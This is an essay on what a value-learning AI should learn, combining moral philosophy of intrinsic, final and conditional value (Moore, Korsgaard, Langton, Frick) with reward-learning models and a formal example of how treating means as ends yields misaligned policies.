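# Conditional and Intrinsic Value, Subjectivist Theories of Personal Good, and What a Value-Learning System Should Learn

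## The question and its terms

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what it should aim at from human behaviour, judgements or feedback, so that its designers do not have to specify the aim in advance. This raises questions in moral philosophy. Some things are good as ends and others only as means. Some may be good only as long as somebody cares about them. Some are good for one person without making the world better. A system that confuses these kinds of good will promote the wrong things, and philosophers disagree about which things are the wrong ones.

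Ana plays the violin for the sake of playing, so playing is an end for her. She also pays for lessons, which are a means, because she would drop them if they stopped improving her playing. Suppose that playing is good for her only while she cares about it, so that it would add nothing to her life if she lost all interest in music. Her caring is then a condition for playing to be good for her, rather than a means to playing or the end she plays for.

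An AI assistant can see Ana's calendar, payments and messages. It has to work out from her choices whether to promote more playing, more lessons, a stronger interest in music, or something underlying them all, such as her pleasure.

### How a system learns a reward function

A *reward function* assigns a number to a state of the world or to a whole course of events, and a system in training adjusts its behaviour to make that number as high as it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers supply the function. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, thinks there is very little chance that anyone can specify it completely and correctly for the real world. He gives the example of social media software that selects content to maximise clicks and, in the process, learns to make users more predictable.

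A value-learning system infers its utility function instead of using one written by hand. According to the reference entry *Value Learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested the method in 2011. His agent starts with a set of possible utility functions, each with a probability, and evaluates its actions using all of them, given what it has observed so far.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general form for the inference. They treat each thing a person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and they assume that people choose better-scoring options more often, though not always. In its simplest version the model is

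$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r$ is the reward function that the system is trying to find and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random and carries no information. As $\beta$ grows, the person almost never errs.

Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about Ana's free evenings. Either playing the violin scores 1 and watching a film scores 0, or the reverse. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she plays on a given evening is 0.73 if playing scores higher and 0.27 if the film does. Each evening she plays therefore multiplies the odds that playing scores higher by about 2.7, and five in a row raise even odds to about 148 to 1.

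Ratings and statements fit the same scheme. If Ana rates one practice plan above another, she has chosen between two options. If she switches off a practice session that the assistant is running, she has rejected the option of letting it run, and the system can infer that she prefers the interrupted course of events to the one that would have followed. Only courses of events have scores, so when an option is a sentence or a press of the off switch, a further function translates it into the course of events it stands for. Jeon and colleagues count even the state of a room as evidence, since shoes in a neat row by the door suggest that somebody wanted them there.

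Developers of language models draw the same kind of inference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes demonstrations, preferences, behaviours and choices as the evidence for reward functions, and warns that such data is often noisy, partial or biased.

Some uses of these methods require little more than imitation. A system that copies how Ana books her lessons can at best book them as well as she does. *What is ambitious value learning?* reserves the term "ambitious value learning" for the larger task of learning a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a capable system could do better for people than they would have done for themselves.

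### The target and the evidence

After five evenings, the assistant is nearly sure that playing scores higher than films, but it is still open what the score measures. A value learner's *target* is the fact that would make its reward function correct or incorrect, and its *evidence* is whatever it learns from. Ana's five evenings are evidence about what she chooses, what gives her pleasure, what she would want if she knew more, and how her skill is developing. A learner could have any of these as its target.

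Russell distinguishes the target from the evidence in his own proposal. The target is the machine's only objective, to realize human preferences. The evidence is human behaviour, which is the ultimate source of information about those preferences. Between these two principles he places another, that the machine is initially uncertain about what the preferences are.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that evidence alone cannot settle what a system should learn, however much of it there is. What people do and believe are matters of fact, and people can be mistaken in both. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are clearly unethical. He also notes that any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and that it may be impossible to choose among them without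 controversial assumptions about how rational people are. The example reached odds of 148 to 1 so quickly only because it allowed just two hypotheses.

Ana's choices are also ambiguous because she chooses both to pay for lessons and to play, and choosing something doesn't show whether she values it as a means or as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a small formal example to show that even slightly confusing the two can cause severe misalignment. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly argues that inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for inferring rewards from behaviour, recovers a person's preferences (the total subjective value of each outcome to them) and not the underlying reward function that helped produce those preferences.

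Nor is it clear what "what Ana values" refers to. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, separates several ways in which people treat things as valuable:

- choices, and dispositions to choose;
- evaluative attitudes, such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good;
- the values that her brain attaches to actions and outcomes below the level of awareness;
- dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable, such as a disposition to take pleasure in certain sounds.

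A learner could take any of these, or some combination, as its target. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala regards the lack of a satisfactory definition of human values as an obstacle to building any system meant to learn those values and act on them.

The target also differs from the goal that designers give the machine. They might have the assistant follow Ana's instructions but judge it by whether her life goes better. The alignment reference entry *Immediate Goods* makes this distinction for lists of desirable outcomes. Adopting such a list as one's view of value means judging the AI's results by it, without settling which explicit goals the AI should have.

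### Good for a person and good absolutely

Butlin proposes a basic test for any target that consists of a person's own values. If the person's life scored highly by those values, it would have to be good for that person. The test relies on the notion of *well-being*, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. Something is *good for a person* when it makes their life go better for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this kind of value from moral and aesthetic value. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question.

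Other things may be *good absolutely*, that is, good without being good for anyone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example of something that is good for a person but may not be good absolutely. John is a healthy villain, and his health is good for him, just as Jane's health is good for her. One may still deny that his being healthy is good absolutely, and even call it bad, because he is a villain. These claims are consistent because whether John's health is good for him is a separate question from whether it makes the world better. An assistant serving John would look after his health, but one whose task was to improve the world might have reason not to.

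Something can also have value without being good for anyone. A beautiful painting in a world without people would be an example, if it has value there.

Not everyone accepts that there are two notions. In 1903, the British philosopher G. E. Moore took absolute goodness as basic and thought that "good for me" made no sense as an addition to it. Moore held that when someone calls pleasure their own good, they can mean only that the pleasure they get is good, or that their getting it is good. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025.

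Those who accept the notion of well-being disagree about what it consists in. Hedonists say it is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), this seems to allow that a thing could benefit you even if you were indifferent to it. So Ana's playing might be good for her because she enjoys it, because she wants to do it, or because playing well is an achievement. Subjectivists about well-being generalise the condition in her case. They hold that nothing is good for a person unless that person has, or under stated conditions would have, a favourable attitude to it.

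### Two candidate targets

Suppose the assistant now serves a whole town, where Ana is one of many residents. Its target could be the *combined good of persons*, in which case it would learn what is good for each resident and promote some combination of the results. Butlin describes a version in which an AI that serves the public good learns what many people value and then promotes an aggregate of it.

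A system with this target needs an account of what makes something good for a person, and evidence about each person to apply it to. It also needs a scale for comparing Ana's gain from an hour's practice with her neighbour's loss of an hour's sleep, and a rule for combining the two. Russell leaves this last part as an open research problem. The difficulties he lists include the preferences of evil people, preferences for having more than others, and comparing different people's preferences. Gabriel adds the question of who counts, since future people and non-human animals have interests too.

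The other candidate is a *fixed list of intrinsic goods*, which the system promotes wherever it can. The philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the most comprehensive lists in 1973. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, the just distribution of goods, freedom, peace, "adventure and novelty", and a good reputation. In the alignment literature, *William Frankena's list of terminal values* quotes it in full as a list of things that people value for their own sake and not only for their consequences.

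For this target, the system mainly needs the list and some reason to trust it. It must be able to recognize each item in the world, for example by telling friendship from what merely resembles it, and it must have weights for when items compete, as peace and adventure do. It needs to know what Ana wants only insofar as that helps it predict where the goods on the list will be found. The list must also contain no means disguised as ends, which people tend to include when they write one quickly. *Immediate Goods* gives the example of a cure for cancer. A cure that met some technical definition but left nobody healthier would disappoint whoever had asked for it, because they wanted people to be healthier or happier.

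An assistant can give different advice on the same evidence depending on which of the two targets it has. Suppose playing music was good for Ana only while she cared about music, and she stops caring. An assistant that aims at the combined good of persons then has no reason, for her sake, to encourage her to play, while an assistant that promotes beauty and achievement wherever they occur still has a reason to encourage her.

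The fixed-list target differs from an objective list theory of well-being, though the two are easy to confuse. The fixed-list target counts knowledge or beauty as good in its own right. Frankena's list, for example, includes a just distribution of goods, which is hard to assign to any one person as their good. An objective list theory is about what is good *for* people, so a system could use it to fill in the account of personal good that the combined-good target requires.

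### Rival and mixed targets

There are other candidates besides these two. Gabriel distinguishes six things designers might align a system with, mostly considering the case of one person and one machine. For Ana's lessons, the six differ as follows.

| What the system aligns with | What Ana's assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Books the Thursday lesson she asked for, although the teacher is away on Thursday |
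| Expressed intentions | Gathers that she wants a lesson this week and books Friday |
| Revealed preferences | Registers that she has skipped three lessons to watch television, and stops booking |
| Informed preferences | Estimates whether she would still skip them if she knew how much she will have forgotten by summer |
| Interest or well-being | Does what is best for her, objectively speaking, whatever she has been choosing |
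| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, and so considers the neighbour who is trying to sleep |

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these and are chosen through fair procedures. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a whole family of targets. They call an approach preferentist if it models people as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences and treats alignment with a person as matching those preferences.

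In *Positive Alignment*, a mixed proposal, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) take human flourishing as the aim. They point out that preferences and well-being often diverge, as when users prefer flattery to truth. They sort theories of the good life into four families, the usual three plus perfectionism, the view that a good life develops characteristic human capacities. They decline to choose among the four, and they want individuals and communities to keep the authority to decide which goals a system pursues for them.

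The hybrid theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes are a different mixture, on which certain goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy desires. An assistant with this kind of target would encourage Ana to play the violin for as long as she cared about it. Once she stopped caring, it would stop encouraging her, even with musical achievement still on its list of goods.

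## Valuable in itself, as an end, or on a condition

If Ana's playing is good for her only while she cares about music, its goodness depends on something besides the playing. On the traditional view in moral philosophy, her playing is therefore not good as an end, since a thing is good for its own sake only if its goodness depends solely on what it is like in itself. G. E. Moore gave the view its standard form, and much of the later debate is about whether it conflates distinct ideas.

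### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore proposed testing whether a thing is intrinsically good by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe, and asking whether its existence would be good. Money fails the test because there would be nothing to buy. Pleasure seems to pass, but Moore denied that it is the only thing that does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it absurd that hedonists have to prefer a world containing only pleasure to a world with slightly less pleasure that also has knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty.

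In 1922 Moore added that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic properties. This explains why the test should work, since value of that kind would survive the removal of everything else. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) specifies which properties count. A thing's internal properties include its relations to its own parts, so having four seats is an internal property of a car, but having belonged to somebody famous is not.

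The test is imperfect. Rarity passes it, since a thing alone in the universe is presumably as rare as a thing can be. But Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, doubts that rarity is intrinsically valuable, and rarity hardly depends on what a thing is like in itself.

By stipulation, playing the violin is worth nothing to Ana when nobody cares about it, so her playing has no intrinsic value by Moore's standard. But Moore's *principle of organic unities* says that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought very good, although the consciousness and the object have little or no value separately. W. D. Ross's example was that it is better for a good person to be happy and a bad one unhappy than the other way round, though the two arrangements contain the same ingredients.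 On this principle, playing and caring about it could be worth a great deal together even if each is worth nothing alone.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moore assumed that what is good as an end is good intrinsically. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this merges two distinctions. The distinction between final and instrumental value separates ends from means, while the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns whether a thing's value comes from itself or from something else. The proper opposite of "instrumental" is therefore "final", and a thing could be good as an end even if its value comes from something else.

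Merging the two contrasts creates a problem in Ana's case. If her playing is good only because she finds it pleasant, its value is extrinsic. Someone who equates extrinsic with instrumental value must then say that her playing is a mere means to pleasure, which is the consequence Korsgaard singles out. A pill that gave Ana the same pleasure would then serve just as well. If we keep the contrasts separate, we can say instead that playing itself is good for her as an end, on the condition that she enjoys it.

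Korsgaard finds this structure in Kant. For Kant, the only thing good without any condition is a good will, roughly the will of someone who does what is right because it is right. A good will keeps its worth even when it achieves nothing. Everybody wants happiness for its own sake, so it is an end, but its value is conditional because Kant thinks it is good only when a good will accompanies it.

Interpretations differ on what the good will contributes. Langton considers whether happiness is good because it helps people to do their duty, because good people deserve it, or because a person of good will chooses it. She takes Kant's main reason to be desert, since he writes that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a good will. Korsgaard favours the third explanation, reading Kant as holding that people give value to their ends by rationally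 choosing them. She later held that everything good is good for someone.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, extends the idea of conditional value to nearly everything people pursue. A means has conditional value because its value depends on the end it serves. Most ends have conditional value too, because their value depends on human needs, desires and circumstances. On her reading, Aristotle separates the ends for which a person would choose to be born from those a person chooses only given that they are alive. If every end needed a further condition to justify it, justification would never finish, so she concludes that something must be unconditionally good and give everything else its value.

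Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject that last step. They point out that the condition of a thing's goodness need not itself be good, either conditionally or unconditionally. Ana's caring about music could make playing good for her even if there is nothing good about caring. The disagreement between the two readings of her case, below, is largely about whether that is so.

### The coat, the pen and the dress

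Korsgaard's claim needs examples of things that are good as ends because of their relations to other things. Three have dominated the debate.

Korsgaard's own example is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a plastic parka that kept the cold out better, so they don't value it only as a means. But nobody would think about coats if people did not feel the cold, and the value people place on mink also depends on economics and symbolism. Korsgaard concludes that such a coat can be good for its own sake on the condition that it is useful, and she says the same of beautifully enamelled frying pans.

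Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that people can still reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world would be worse if someone destroyed it. An exact duplicate from the same workshop would not have this value, so the value cannot come from the pen's internal properties.

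The third is a dress of Princess Diana's, which people value because it belonged to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain why people came to value the dress, but that those who idolize her do not simply find it useful as a means to that feeling. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human has touched it, and which would keep its value even if nobody could ever go there.

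They regard these as better examples than the one Korsgaard began with, an end that is good because somebody takes an interest in it. Ana may value playing for its sound and its difficulty. Those features, which are internal to playing, would then make it good, so its value would be intrinsic in Moore's sense after all, even if her interest in music gives them this power. Similarly, the position on a chessboard determines whether a move is legal, even though it does so because of the conventions of chess, which are not on the board. The dress avoids this problem because people value it partly for having belonged to Diana, which is not internal to the dress.

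The chess comparison also shows that "caring makes playing good" is ambiguous. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that if preferences confer value, people's actual preferences might confer it even on things in imagined situations where those preferences are absent. Ana's present love of music could then make playing good in a future where she no longer loves music. This can't happen in her case, because playing is stipulated to be good for her only at times when she cares.

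### Do the examples survive?

In *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, Tucker (2017) argues that the pen, the dress and the coat fail as examples by the standards of the philosophers who use them. On one common account, final value is not derivative, meaning that a thing's final value does not come from the value of something else. Tucker then reasons about the pen as follows.

1. If the pen has final value, it has it because of its instrumental value. Kagan himself says that most or all of it is due to the pen's role in bringing about a great good.
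2. The pen had instrumental value because something else, the result of the signing, was valuable.
3. So if the pen has final value, it has it because something else is valuable, which the account forbids.

The same argument applies to the coat, which would have no value if keeping warm had none. Defenders of the dress example say that the dress is valuable just because Diana owned it, but Tucker replies that it would lose its value if Diana had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life. He makes similar arguments against two other accounts of final value. On the first, only things that merit being cared about for themselves have final value. On the second, a thing with final value must contribute directly to the value of the world. Tucker thinks the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, which depends on people's feelings and is always value *for* someone.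 He concedes that a few examples, including the untouched wilderness, may escape his argument.

The argument depends on Tucker's broad use of "because", which covers anything that even partly explains a thing's value, including mere conditions. Langton mentions Jonathan Dancy's example of a condition that isn't a source. Some jokes are funny only when the person they mock is in the room, but that person isn't the source of the humour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that a thing could be good in its own right because it is a means to something, whatever that something is worth. This supports the coat example more than the pen example. A pen that had signed a trivial customs order would not be worth preserving, so the importance of emancipation does seem to be a source of the pen's value.

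Either way, the charge does not apply to Ana's playing. The value of her playing depends on her caring, but her caring need not be valuable, so this dependence does not show that playing inherits its value from another good. It also does not matter that sentimental value is always value for someone, because the question was what is good for Ana.

### States of affairs as the bearers of value

Moore's defenders can also reply that the value belongs to a fact about the object rather than to the object itself. Ross held that only facts have intrinsic value. On this view, any intrinsic value in the frying pan case belongs to the fact that the pan plays a certain role in people's lives. That role is part of the fact, though it is external to the pan. If we treat every example this way, final value again depends on internal properties.

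There are reasons to treat all value as the value of states of affairs. Preferences seem to be about states of affairs, since somebody who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. States of affairs are also what people can bring about, and values are easier to add up when they all belong to things of one type.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the reply gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can identify the right state of affairs for the dress. It might be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. It is also far from obvious that the dress's existence makes the world better. Promoting something is only one way of responding to its value. People also cherish dresses and protect wildernesses, and those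 responses are directed at the things themselves.

That is a good defence of the dress, but it helps little with Ana's case. Playing is something a person can bring about, rather than an object to cherish. The value could still belong either to her playing or to the larger state of affairs in which she plays and cares about it.

Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, argues for attaching value to the larger state that includes the condition. Suppose that the friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. One can attach the value to their friendship or to their happy friendship, but attaching it to both would count one good twice. It would also be strange to call the friendship good on the condition that it is happy while denying that their happy friendship is good. Tucker prefers the happy friendship because it contains everything needed to explain its own value.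 The argument generalizes to any state of affairs that is good only when some outside condition holds, since there is always a wider state that includes the condition and is good unconditionally.

Double counting is a serious worry for anybody who wants to add values up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole made up of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. The whole should be worth 60. But each pair of goods is also a part of it, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50, so adding up all the parts gives 180.

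But double counting shows only that one has to choose, and Tucker's case for choosing the wider state is less decisive. A defender of conditional value can agree that the happy friendship is good, and add that it is good because the friendship is good under those circumstances. There is the same amount of value on both descriptions, so to see whether the choice matters, one has to compare what each gives people reason to do.

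### Conditional value as a third distinction

Langton agrees with Korsgaard that the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value is separate from the contrast between ends and means, but thinks that Korsgaard's categories leave gaps. For example, Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects, so it is neither an end nor a means for him. And penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody valued it. Langton therefore treats instrumental value as one kind of extrinsic value, the kind a thing has because of its effects.

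Her deeper objection is to Korsgaard's claim that ends which get their value from being chosen are *objectively* good. Korsgaard calls a thing objectively good if it is good unconditionally, or if it is good on a condition that is met. Langton observes that by this definition, if strawberry ice cream is good on the condition that I like it, and I do, then it is objectively good, and any subjectivist would count as an objectivist. Langton prefers a test from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether people value a thing because it is good or it is good because they value it. Korsgaard gives the second answer about happiness, which makes its value subjective.

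Langton's example is Maria von Herbert, a young student of Kant's philosophy who wrote to him in the 1790s after a love affair ended. Maria described a vast emptiness and said that nothing attracted her. If happiness is good only because people value it, it is not good for Maria while she does not value it, and Langton expects most people who believe in objective goods to find this wrong. In later work, Korsgaard says that human beings give value even to themselves. Langton infers that Maria would then have no value, because she does not value herself. Langton thinks Kant would have rejected this, because for him a person's worth does not depend on anyone's valuing it.

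Korsgaard's later view also reveals a third distinction, between intrinsic and unconditional value, which she and many others had equated. If people give value to themselves, that value is conditional, because it depends on an act of valuing. It is also intrinsic, because the act relates a person only to herself, so someone alone in the universe could have that value. Langton compares it to being three-legged, a property that involves a relation, but only to the thing's own parts.

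Whether something's value is conditional is a separate question from whether it is intrinsic and from whether it is final. If Kant is right, deserved happiness is good as an end, but its value is extrinsic and conditional. That value may still be objective, because whether someone deserves to be happy does not depend on what anyone wants.

### Two readings of one condition

Suppose playing is worth 10 to Ana only if she cares about it. On the *whole reading*, which follows Moore's organic unities, the 10 is the value of playing and caring together. On the *conditional reading*, the 10 is the value of playing itself, which it has only on the condition that she cares about it.

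| Case | Whole reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cares and plays | Worth 10 | Worth 10 |
| Ana cares but does not play | Worth 0, and 10 is missing | Worth 0, and 10 is missing |
| Ana plays but does not care | Worth 0, and 10 is missing | Worth 0, and nothing is missing |
| Ana neither cares nor plays | Worth 0, and 10 is missing | Worth 0, and nothing is missing |

The amounts of value are the same on both readings, but the readings differ about what counts as a loss. On the whole reading, every other case falls short of the one in which Ana cares about playing and plays, so there is always a reason to move her into that case, even if that means making her care. On the conditional reading, the only case that falls short is the one in which she cares about playing and doesn't get to, because when she doesn't care, she isn't missing any good.

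A little algebra makes the difference exact. Let $c$ be 1 if Ana cares and 0 if she does not, and let $p$ be 1 if she plays and 0 if she does not. The whole reading gives each case the score

$$W = 10\,c\,p.$$

One way of turning the conditional reading into a score is to count only shortfalls:

$$S = -10\,c\,(1-p).$$

The difference between the scores, $W - S = 10c$, depends on whether Ana cares about music, not on whether she plays. Both scores therefore rank the options the same way in any choice that doesn't change her interest in music. Playing adds 10 to both scores if she cares and nothing to either if she doesn't.

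The two readings disagree when a choice affects what Ana cares about. Suppose she has lost interest in music, and her assistant could revive it with a month of playlists and reminders, after which she would play. Her annoyance during that month would count as −3. The plan takes her from 0 to 7 on the whole reading, which gives the assistant reason to go ahead, but from 0 to −3 on the conditional reading.

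The assistant cannot learn which score is right by watching Ana choose between playing and a film on evenings when her interest is steady, however many evenings it watches. On such evenings $10c$ is the same for both options, and in the choice model described earlier, adding the same amount to every option's score does not change the probabilities of her choices. Theories that say a person's good consists in getting what they want differ in a similar way over whether satisfied desires are goods to be produced.

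### Frick's conditional reasons

The conditional reading needs an account of how there can be a reason to provide a good when its condition holds but no reason to bring the condition about. Johann Frick developed one for population ethics, the study of how to evaluate choices that affect who will exist. His dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (Frick 2014), defends the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than not existing, but no reason to create a life simply because it would be worth living.

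The asymmetry is hard to defend if well-being is something to promote, since a happy new life adds well-being to the world just as a miserable one adds suffering. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) rejects that premise and argues that reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on those people existing. Frick compares this to promising. People who make a promise have reason to keep it, but nobody has reason to make promises just so that the world will contain more kept ones.

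According to Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Frick's account combines a "wide-scope" conditional principle with two rules of inference. A wide-scope reason applies to a whole if-then statement, so here it would be a reason to make it true that *if* a person exists, their life goes well. One can satisfy this by making the person's life go well or by not creating them, so it never yields a reason to create anybody. If a child's life would be bad whatever anyone did, the only way to satisfy it is not to create the child, which gives the other half of the asymmetry.

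Frick's cases concern existence, but the same structure fits Ana. The assistant would have reason to ensure that if Ana cares about playing, she plays, but no reason to give her an interest she lacks. It would even have a reason not to awaken a passion for the violin in someone who could never get one. The whole reading doesn't provide that reason, because on that reading caring without playing is no worse than doing neither.

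The fit is imperfect because a person's interests can be taken away, but the fact that she has existed cannot. If Ana cares about playing and has no time for it, the assistant could satisfy the conditional by finding her time or by putting her off music. Either way, the shortfall score $S$ rises from −10 to 0. The score also gives no reason to keep her interest alive. If she were playing and stopped caring tomorrow, $S$ would stay at 0, whereas on the whole reading there would be a loss of 10. To rule out putting her off music, a defender of the conditional reading could add a rule that treats the interests Ana already has as fixed. Given that she cares, there would then be a reason for her to play and none to make her indifferent.

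Philosophers still dispute Frick's account in population ethics. Bykvist and Campbell judge it more plausible than earlier defences of the asymmetry, but also criticize it. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, charges Frick with equivocating over "state-regarding reasons". According to the post, he introduces the term for reasons to cause valuable things to exist, but later uses it to draw a different distinction. If so, his argument has a gap, because one could help people for their own sakes and still think there is reason to create more of them.

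Neither reading is safe for a value learner in every case. The whole reading gives a system a constant reason to change people's interests, and the system would favor the interests that are easiest to create and satisfy. Yet parents who introduce a child to music do not seem to be making a mistake, and the conditional reading alone cannot explain what they get right. The conditional reading has more trouble with Maria von Herbert, who cares about nothing. If every good for her depends on her caring about it, her life lacks nothing and she would gain nothing from being helped to care again. A defender of the conditional reading can avoid this conclusion by allowing at least one good that does not depend on being cared about, such as the ability to take an interest in things.

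## How a learner mistakes means and conditions for ends

Ana's payments and diary show that she repeatedly chooses violin lessons. The lessons are only a means for her, but an assistant that learns from her choices in the usual way will tend to score them as if she valued them for their own sake. It can also mistake a condition, that she cares about music, for an end. There are remedies for the mistake about means, at least in principle, but they don't correct the mistake about conditions.

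### Fitting scores to pairwise choices

Much of the evidence for a reward function comes from comparisons between two short courses of events, called *trajectories*. A person sees two clips of a robot, or two practice plans, and picks one. With only two options, the choice model described earlier becomes the *logistic model*:

$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\big(R(h) - R(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

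Here $h$ and $h'$ are the two trajectories, $R(h)$ is the sum of the rewards along $h$, and the person's reliability is fixed at 1. If one trajectory's total reward is 3 points higher, the person has a 95% chance of choosing it.

To fit a reward function, a program starts with arbitrary scores and calculates how probable they make each of the person's recorded choices. It then adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Suppose Ana compares pairs of weeks that differ only in whether she has a lesson or a free hour, and picks the week with the lesson 88 times out of 100. The best-fitting scores put a lesson about 2 points above a free hour, because $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88.

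This goes wrong if she picked the lesson to improve her playing next month. $R(h)$ counts only rewards within the week, so the program has to credit the later benefit to the lesson itself.

### Choices that look ahead

People seem to choose with later benefits in mind. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone comparing short passages of chess. Even if they only want to win, they will usually prefer the passage in which their opponent loses a queen. A program that fits the logistic model to these choices may infer that they value capturing queens for its own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that the chess program AlphaZero also came to treat its queen as valuable, but would sacrifice it to win. AlphaZero could keep the means and the end apart because its designers had specified what counted as winning, whereas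 a value learner has to infer the end from people's choices.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of paths in a simple driving game on a grid, after teaching them the scoring rules. Subjects given no special instructions tended to judge a path by how good its decisions were, given what the vehicle could still achieve, and not just by the points it collected on the way. They knew what each square was worth, so ignorance of the scores does not explain this.

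Marklund and Van Roy's model builds this foresight in. They replace $R(h)$ with the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the state where the trajectory ends:

$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Big(\big[R(h) + V(s_{\text{end}})\big] - \big[R(h') + V(s'_{\text{end}})\big]\Big)$$

$R$ now covers the rewards before the final state, and the state value $V$ covers the reward the person expects from that state onwards. The person's expectations may be mistaken.

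### How a small confusion becomes a large one

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask what happens when a learned reward function $\hat r$ mixes true reward with state value. They say that $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, after any shift or stretch of its scale,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some weight $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the reliability parameter of the earlier choice model. $V_*(s)$ is the total amount by which reward from $s$ onwards exceeds or falls short of the long-run average, assuming the best possible behaviour.

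Their example has three states, which could stand for an ordinary day, a day of gruelling rehearsal and the day of a concert in Ana's life. The states have rewards of 0, −1 and $M$, where $M$ is large. If Ana tries to get a concert booking on an ordinary day, she succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and rehearses the next day. She can then rehearse for another day or move on to the concert, which is certain to happen. After the concert she returns to ordinary days.

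Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. If Ana always tries to move on, an average cycle has 100 ordinary days, one rehearsal and one concert. She gets 19 points in 102 days, or about 0.186 a day, which is the best average possible. The worst possible average is −1 a day, which she gets if she stays in rehearsal forever.

A rehearsal day is unpleasant but has a high state value, because reaching it means the long wait for a booking is over. If an ordinary day has a state value of 0, a rehearsal day's is 18.63 and a concert day's is 19.81. Suppose the assistant maximizes its average score using an $\hat r$ that gives some weight to these state values.

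| Weight $\beta$ | $\hat r$ for a rehearsal day | Average $\hat r$ if she always moves on | What the assistant chooses | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | Moving on | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Moving on | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Endless rehearsal | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Endless rehearsal | −1 |

The confusion does no harm until the weight reaches about 0.061, above which the assistant switches to the worst policy available. The concert day still scores far higher than the other two days, but Ana can rehearse every day and can only rarely give a concert.

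When $M$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small, the tipping point is close to $1/M + \epsilon$, so the assistant is more sensitive to the confusion when the concert is more valuable and rarer. Theorem 1 shows that for any minimum weight $\beta_*$, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximizes an $\hat r$ with at least that weight has a true average reward of −1. The proof's bounds are loose. For $\beta_* = 0.1$ it requires $M$ to be above 900, although 20 was enough in the table.

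Theorem 2 explains where the confusion comes from. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes that they count only the rewards inside each trajectory. Each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, one ending in $s$ and the other in $s'$. The reward of the shared starting state cancels out, so the person picks the first step with probability $\sigma(V(s) - V(s'))$. The learner interprets the same probability as $\sigma(\hat r(s) - \hat r(s'))$. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the fitted scores must satisfy

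$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

for every pair of states. The learner has then recovered the state values exactly and treats them as rewards, which is conflation with a weight of 1.

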